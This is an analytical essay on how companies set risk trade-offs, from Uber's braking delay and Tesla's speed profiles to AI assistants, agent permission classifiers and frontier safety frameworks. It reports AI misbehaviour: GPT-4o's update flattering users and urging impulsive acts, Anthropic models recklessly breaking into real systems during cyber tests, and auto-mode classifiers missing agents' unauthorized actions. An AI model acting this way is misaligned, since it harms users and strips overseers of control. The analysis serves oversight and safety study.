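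The delay explains only part of this outcome. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency. Uber also limited how fast the braking force could build up. By a simple calculation, braking at once under that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. If the car had immediately used the full braking force that police measured on that road, it would have stopped just short of her. According to Uber's simulation, later software that tracked pedestrians better would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

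Another of Uber's settings is harder to defend. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe. By then it had already checked the danger for a full second, so the risk of a false alarm was a weaker reason not to brake hard. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but concluded that failing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

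Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. Both companies said it was incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But in a British research organization's track test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it.

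Uber's settings made sense only if the operator was reliable. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly. Without an operator, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real danger exceeds 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. If an operator catches 99% of the dangers that the software ignores, ignoring one is on average only 10 times as bad as braking needlessly, and the threshold rises to about 9%. But the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If an operator misses 34% of those dangers, the threshold should be about 0.3%.

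Uber had little basis for assuming a high figure. Its supervisors seldom reviewed the videos of operators at work, and research has long found that people are bad at watching for rare failures in automated systems. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to put more cars on the road.

The NTSB does not name the person who chose the one-second delay. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Uber also faced commercial pressure. Streetsblog (2018), citing a report by the journalist Timothy Lee, wrote that the company was rushing to meet an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. It also cited Lee's explanation that cautious software brakes more often when it doesn't need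 to, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

Herzberg had no part in any of these choices. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, each car had two people in it and Volvo's emergency braking was on, because engineers had changed the radar frequencies and settled which system would control the brakes.

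Uber had also shortened the delay step by step, checking for false alarms, and then removed it. It reported no increase in needless hard braking. These tests took place at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, and the software had improved by then, so they don't prove that the delay was unnecessary in 2018. But a similar trial on a closed track before the crash could have shown how much safety Uber was giving up and how many false alarms it was avoiding.

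### Tesla's speed profiles

Uber's trade-off was part of the software, where few people could see it, but Tesla lets drivers choose a similar trade-off from a menu. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five "speed profiles" for Tesla's driver assistance system, which steers and brakes by itself but requires constant supervision. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard follows the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes more often. The descriptions give no figure for how far any profile may exceed the limit.

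Tesla owners could once choose how far above the speed limit the car would go, but Tesla replaced that setting with the profiles in October 2025, according to a columnist for Electrek (2026). According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has called a maximum speed set by the driver an "anti pattern", meaning a bad design, and the company has no plans to restore it. Tesla wants the software to learn the preferences of the people in the car instead. Each profile's behavior can also change considerably from one software update to the next, according to the same report. A driver who chose Standard in the spring may therefore have a different risk setting by autumn without having changed profiles.

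There is a reasonable case for letting the car exceed the limit on busy roads, since, as the columnist for Electrek points out, nobody wants a car to do exactly 50 while the traffic around it does 60. But the car also speeds on other roads. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road safety group found the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it. It also tried to overtake cyclists where this is illegal. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 30 saves the driver 30 seconds per kilometer, but the car has 78% more energy if it hits somebody, and most of the added risk falls on people outside the car.

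In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a columnist who tested the speed profiles found that only Sloth stayed within the limit and that Standard, the middle profile, exceeded it by enough to earn a ticket. Tesla decides how fast Standard drives, but the driver has to pay the ticket. The motorist in Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* (2026) insisted that he was not the one driving. However, Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the position of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

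NHTSA contacted Tesla about its Mad Max driving profile in October 2025, just after opening a wider investigation. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes that investigation, which covers about 2.9 million cars. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) followed with detailed questions about red lights, wrong-way driving, improper use of lanes and railroad crossings, but it does not include speeding among the violations. NHTSA is treating these violations as a possible defect, where the system may have failed to do what it should. That approach does not fit well with a profile that exceeds the speed limit on purpose.

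The investigation has also been slow. Tesla had to answer by 19 January 2026, but Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that NHTSA extended the deadline twice, to 9 March. Speeding came up again in October, when NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition about Tesla's roughly 1,000 driverless robotaxis. The petition's evidence consists of three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

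NHTSA has much more data on the opposite error. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year inquiry into "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason. The agency and Tesla received reports on about 25,900 cars. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within a few seconds. NHTSA found no collisions. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and complaints to the agency fell to 19 in 2025.

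Such figures can lead a company to choose less cautious settings. Drivers notice false alarms and complain about them, but when a car drives a little too fast or brakes a little too late, usually nothing happens and nobody files a report. A company that adjusts its software in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms. NHTSA's closing summary does not cover whether the changes that reduced phantom braking also made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles.

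## Risk attitudes and default permissions in AI assistants and agents

Tesla's drivers can choose a speed profile, but people who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude seldom see the settings that determine how much risk it takes. These assistants run on language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An *agent* is a language model that can also act with little supervision, for example by editing files, sending emails or buying things.

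### Where the settings are

| Setting | Who usually chooses it | Commercial pressure on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards used in training | Researchers who train the model | Users' ratings of answers |
| Written rules for the model's behavior | The developer's policy staff, then businesses that build on the model | Complaints about refusals and needless warnings |
| Thresholds of safety classifiers | Safety and security engineers | Legitimate requests blocked, computing costs |
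| Actions an agent may take without asking | The product team, then customers' administrators and users | Interruptions, amount of work finished |
| Measures that decide whether an update ships | Managers responsible for the launch | Users' preferences and usage in trials |

In the later stages of training, a model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and that the weights given to these signals shape the model's behavior. For example, if an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 7 and 9, the honest answer gets the higher total only when popularity has less than 20% of the weight.

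Using the average score is also a choice about risk. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) points out that many popular training methods use only the average reward. Suppose one way of answering medical questions scores 8 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other, when it gives dangerous advice. Its average is 7.02, so these methods favor it over one that always scores 7. Researchers can prevent this with a larger penalty, but they have to know about the rare case and decide how bad it is.

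Written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should behave. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or actions and block those that look dangerous. As with a fraud filter, making a classifier stricter means it misses fewer dangerous cases but blocks more harmless ones. Because these settings work together, no single one reveals how much risk a product takes. For example, a bold model that needs approval before every action may do less damage than a cautious one with unrestricted access to a company's servers.

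### What a risk attitude is

A *risk attitude* is how an agent weighs possible losses against possible gains when the outcome is uncertain. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate it with two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The second pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, yet few people would treat them alike, because the second has an even chance of losing more than a million.

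A *risk-neutral* agent considers only the expected value, so it has no preference between the two bets. A *risk-averse* agent gives up some expected value for more certainty, and a *risk-seeking* agent gives up some for a chance at a better outcome. Most people are risk-averse. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes and other conditions.

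People's choices depend on their attitudes to risk as well as on what they want and believe. Two people may agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there, yet one may take the chance while the other books the dull restaurant. An AI assistant that knew their tastes and the odds would still need to know their risk attitudes to book well for both.

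### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to decide whose risk attitude an agent should have. A *proxy* copies its user's attitude, as a good personal assistant would. The developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* sets or tightly limits its risk attitude, and users choose among tools with known records.

They model the second approach on retirement funds. In a broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, whose largest loss was 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44%. A saver with no training in finance can compare those figures. Tesla's speed profiles offer a similar menu of options but don't come with such figures.

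The case for a proxy is strongest if people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client cares only about money, the adviser has done no harm, but many people would still feel they had lost something. But if a risk attitude is just a strategy for getting what one wants, a tool with a better strategy may serve the user better. A saver who always picks the safest option will probably retire with less money than one who accepts some losses.

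The main argument for letting developers set limits is that users don't bear all the risk. Someone who hates being late might want a self-driving car that goes 30 mph over the speed limit, and a faithful proxy would comply, endangering everyone else on the road. Developers also share responsibility for what their agents do, so they have reason to refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues list five compromises between full deference to the user and one fixed risk attitude for everybody, including deference within limits and defaults that users can partly adjust.

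A developer that doesn't know its users' attitudes to risk still has to pick a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people who decide for others should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless they know otherwise. In her example, a carpool driver doesn't need passengers' consent to make them late by fixing broken seat belts, but does need it to drive them without seat belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution also harms people by depriving them of gains, and that treating a missed gain as less bad than an equal loss is already risk-averse. This reply is persuasive for a diversified investment but weaker for an agent that might delete a company's only copy of its records, since the time saved by not asking first is small compared with that loss.

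A developer may also see less reason for caution than its users do. Many people would refuse a single coin flip that pays $1,000 or costs $750, but would accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 per flip, and the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is only about 7%. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a bet like this to argue that risk aversion makes less sense when automation lets people make many more important choices. But a developer's results reflect the average of bets made by millions of users, while each user may face a particular large bet only once, so a setting can look excellent in the company's figures and still ruin some of its customers.

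The law could settle part of the dispute, particularly for people who are neither users nor developers. So far it has mostly assigned responsibility after something has gone wrong. A Canadian tribunal, for example, made Air Canada honor a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. Courts and legislators would struggle to set a suitable risk attitude for every task, but they could require better information. American retirement plans, for instance, must already show savers each fund's returns over one, five and ten years, next to a market benchmark.

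### Measuring and changing a model's attitude

A developer can change a model's risk attitude by accident while training it for something else. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Before the training, most of its answers to questions about its risk preference were risk-neutral. Afterward, 98% were risk-averse, and instructions to seek risk did not easily reverse the change. The model was also used to predict companies' investment from their earnings calls, and its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the training, close to predicting no change. The model was small and is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

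Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. With neutral instructions, all six scored as average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with those instructions, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. A business that builds on a model can therefore change the model's answers a great deal with one line of text.

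The same researchers then had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for a formula that would predict the choices. The best formula was right 94% of the time for one model but only 60% for another. Guessing would be right about half the time. A model with an average questionnaire score may therefore have no consistent attitude to risk. Further training changed the models' preferences more reliably than instructions did.

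Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured choices in more realistic tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. They also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each choice with the danger rating so that they would not mistake underestimating the danger for willingness to take risks.

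Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task correlated only weakly with the order in the others, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The drone task also separates belief from attitude less well, because the models rated the danger after the flight, when their own choices could have affected the rating.

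Sun and colleagues also report that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, and attribute this to training that averages over many people's preferences. That may be right, but a sample of six usually covers a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. If both groups came from the same normal distribution, the range among the six models would average about half the range among the hundred people.

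Other researchers try to set the attitude deliberately. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four open models to be risk-averse about their own resources. Their reason was that an AI system with harmful goals might then accept a small, certain payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion. They specified the attitude with a formula for the utility of x dollars:

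u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility function values a coin flip for $100 at $38, while a risk-neutral agent values it at $50. Larger prizes add very little, so a coin flip for $1 million is worth only about $69. Such risk aversion might help make cooperation cheap, but a customer would not want an investment agent that turned down an even chance of a million dollars for $70 in cash. The training was about the model's own resources, but in two of the models it also had a weaker effect on choices about a user's money.

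The researchers described the desired character in first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse", and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it. They compared this character training with training on multiple-choice questions about gambles. When they changed the format of the test, the best character-trained versions of two models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for versions trained on the questions. In the other two models, training on the questions worked as well or better. When models trained on the questions could divide a budget freely, they often put all of it on the gamble, even though they had learned to make the opposite choice from a menu.

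In all four models, statements of identity produced more risk aversion than step-by-step procedures did. As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined toward immediate rewards. Anyone who adjusts a risk attitude this way needs to test for changes in other behavior.

Risk attitudes may become easier to control. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose risk aversion can be set at each use. A developer could then record the setting and say who chose it. A proxy must copy particular kinds of user, which looks harder. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports training models to match four types of person. For the risk-seeking type, one model's measured preferences moved in the right direction, but only by about 1 to 5%.

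### Asking a model about its risk attitude

A questionnaire is much easier to run than a realistic test, but the answers may not predict what the model does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) examined this in four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added the same fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answered questionnaires and while it played two games. In both games, the model could keep going for more reward at a growing risk of loss.

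Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking or a cautious personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change how the model played the games in any of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices in the games changed its play in all 16 tests and had little effect on the answers. By combining the two kinds, the researchers could usually make a model's answers more cautious while making its play riskier, or the reverse.

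Evidence about other traits is consistent with this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' behavior. The average correlation was only 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that patterns derived from one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. This seems to conflict with the stable order of models that Sun and colleagues found, but both results can be true. A model may take more risks than other models in most tasks even if no single internal pattern controls its risk-taking in all of them. The safest way to decide whether to deploy an agent is to test it on the task it will do, with the tools it will have.

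### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

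Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. The launch process had no test for flattery. OpenAI's safety tests could stop a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease alone, and it went ahead because the users who tried it had responded well.

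OpenAI carried out most of the release on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had some reason to launch the update, since the unease about it was vague and a company that held back every update that felt odd to somebody would release very few. But the favorable evidence was weaker than it looked. Users' ratings were part of the training reward and also among the measures in the user trial, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the approval it had trained the model to earn. In its first statement, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

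A trial of this kind is also likely to miss rare harms. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to a copy of the first statement on Longterm Wiki. If the update had led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous on impulse, 5,000 people would have been affected, but a trial with 10,000 users would probably have included none of them. Anyone it did include might well have given the model a thumbs-up.

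OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. This is a change in its risk appetite, but the promise doesn't specify how much concern is enough to block a launch or whose concern counts. The company's account also gives no figures for the reward weights or the trial results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case for launching was.

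### Recklessness that nobody chose

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Nobody at the company had chosen this attitude, whereas OpenAI had made a decision that it could later call wrong. Anthropic had seen milder forms of recklessness before, but its checks before release had not revealed that the problem was this severe.

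Part of the problem was that the models, at least in their stated reasoning, tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful. Anthropic looked for the cause of this bias in the models' training and found no single cause. The bias did not become more common over the stage of training that rewarded finishing tasks, although those rewards were an obvious possible cause.

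A risk attitude that emerged from training can have no approval record like the email approving a higher limit that investigators of JPMorgan's losses could find. A developer can discover such an attitude only by watching what its models do. Until then, the main protection is a limit on what the models can do without permission.

### Permission to act without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying close attention. Users could also switch off the requests, which left them with no protection. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

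The agent may read files and edit those in the current project without a check, but most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage has instructions to block anything doubtful. If that stage flags an action, a slower second stage examines it more carefully and can let it through.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
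| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

According to Anthropic, a false positive interrupts the work, though the agent usually finds another way after one retry. A false negative lets through an action the user did not authorize, such as deleting shared files or using somebody else's password. Careful checking also takes computing time, so the second stage examines only what the first one flags.

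If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 needless interruptions for each additional dangerous action it lets through. Ignoring the extra computing, adding the stage makes sense only if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless interruption. If one action in ten thousand is dangerous, both figures rise to about 7,800. The published error rates don't show which of these frequencies is closer to the truth.

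However, a stricter filter can be less safe overall, because annoyed users may switch it off. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions, but disabling all checks lets every one through. If using only the first stage led more than about 11% of users to disable all checks, more dangerous actions would get through than with both stages.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also depends on which cases the testers include. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. The miss rate was that high partly because some actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorized actions that did reach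 it. The stress test used 128 artificial scenarios, so its results don't contradict the 17% figure, but a buyer who saw only one of the two results would get a very different impression of the product than one who saw only the other.

Anthropic originally recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and said it was arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. In October, the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

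The company based this decision on whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. To test this, it had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

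That is strong evidence that people get worse at reviewing requests over a long series. It probably exaggerates the gap, though, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

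The commercial case for auto mode was that its users at business customers completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). That figure has the same weakness, since the most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted auto mode first.

Comparing auto mode with the average user also assumes that users must face so many requests that they become careless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay attention when an agent asks less often and about something that matters. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who have never changed the default will need to know that advice and follow it without being prompted.

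## Release thresholds at AI companies

Before releasing a model, its developer has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. The largest AI companies make this decision under a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. It is the closest thing they have to a bank's written statement of risk appetite, although it covers only the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons.

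### How a framework works

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for models that could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic's rule for novel weapons | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | With the model, a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Risk limit |
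| Test | Trials with people and automated tests, which Anthropic's staff weigh together | VaR model |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of users, and paid searches for ways around the filters | Smaller positions |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Managers who can approve a breach |
| Revision | The same two people propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that selects some of the directors | Authority to change the limit |

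The people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold can also propose moving it. JPMorgan had a similar problem in 2012, when the office that had exceeded its risk limit also developed the risk model that ended the breach. Anthropic has stronger checks, since its board must approve each new version of the policy and the company must publish it, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The board and the trust must also approve any risk assessment that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same danger.

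METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all 12 include a procedure for updating the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

The safeguards also have to be running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to identify, so the extra danger was probably small. But the company's implied risk appetite for those conversations was higher than its stated one.

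### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, while a *risk threshold* sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. Anthropic's rule on novel weapons is a capability threshold, because it does not depend on how many groups want such weapons or how likely those groups are to get past the safeguards.

Other industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

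Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The company chooses an acceptable risk, models the steps that lead from a capability to harm, and finds the capability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each has a 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and the model's help then turns a failed attempt into a successful one 2% of the time. That adds 0.01 attacks a year, or one every hundred years. If the acceptable rate is one every thousand years, the company can strengthen its safeguards until each group has only a 0.5% chance of getting past them, or it can set the capability threshold at 0.2% and hold back any model that turns failure into success more often than that.

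Such estimates are very uncertain. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result ranges from one attack in about 4 years to one in about 2,700. A company that wanted to get under the limit without reducing the risk could lower its estimate of each input by a little more than half, and it would be hard to prove any of the new figures wrong.

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons to set risk thresholds anyway:

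- They concern the harm itself, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless.
- They can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for different dangers, so a company can spend its safety budget where it does the most good.
- They tie an estimate to a decision, so the company can't produce the estimate and then ignore it.
- They settle what is acceptable before the company has a finished model and a reason to be lenient.
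- They leave the company free to adopt better safeguards later.

They also give four reasons for caution. Risk estimates for AI are unreliable, and a general-purpose technology can cause harm in too many ways to model them all. A limit on estimated risk also rewards low estimates. Finally, somebody has to make hard trade-offs between harms, benefits and the cost of safeguards.

German banks gave lower default estimates when those estimates determined their capital requirements, which supports the worry about low estimates. However, under a capability threshold the same incentive applies to the wording of the threshold and the choice of tests, where a change is harder to measure. Avoiding hard trade-offs is also a weak reason to prefer capability thresholds, since a company that sets one makes the same trade-offs without writing them down.

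Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic wants the industry to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" but gives no figure.

### Anthropic's revisions

A company whose model reaches a threshold has much the same options as JPMorgan had. It can add safeguards, hold the model back, raise the threshold, change the test, or decide that some of the danger no longer counts. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 and published its reasons.

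In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic clearly raised a limit after breaching it, but its explanation that the short interval led to rushed tests is believable. The three-day delay endangered nobody.

The same revision weakened a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Reaching it would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, but would now trigger only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the capability did not justify those safeguards at the level it first chose. Its models were not close to that level. By METR's later estimate, the best of them could complete about half of programming tasks that take a person less than half an hour, while Anthropic's test used tasks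 that take an expert two to eight hours. Weakening a threshold is easier to trust when no model is about to reach it. The revision also added a new threshold for models that speed up AI research.

The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had not required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, since it released its first models under the standard later that month. This resembles reclassifying positions so that they no longer count. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to obtain a stolen copy. The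 argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The new version instead makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not.

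This change was closer to removing a limit than to raising one. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that has one can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither condition covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, when a company is probably most tempted to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

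The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, defends the change with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also removed a source of pressure to finish safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped develop the original idea, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that can't train its next model until its safeguards are ready has a strong reason to finish them. Anthropic now hopes to create that pressure with public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

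Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports are useful, but Anthropic both writes them and decides whether they are convincing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. A threshold from March 2025 had covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new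 wording excludes other ways a model could help.

Two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it judged below the new threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model might well have crossed the threshold as worded in March 2025. Because the February rewrite also came after that wording, the May revision may account for only part of the difference.

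There is a good innocent explanation for the rewording, although it looks like raising a limit just before a breach. "Uplift" is vague, since even a textbook provides some, and the scarcity of experts is probably much of what prevents such weapons today. The rewording also saved Anthropic less effort than it might seem. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons anyway. If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's recommendations would also have called for security against well-resourced attackers who might steal the model, but the company had already stopped promising to follow those recommendations.

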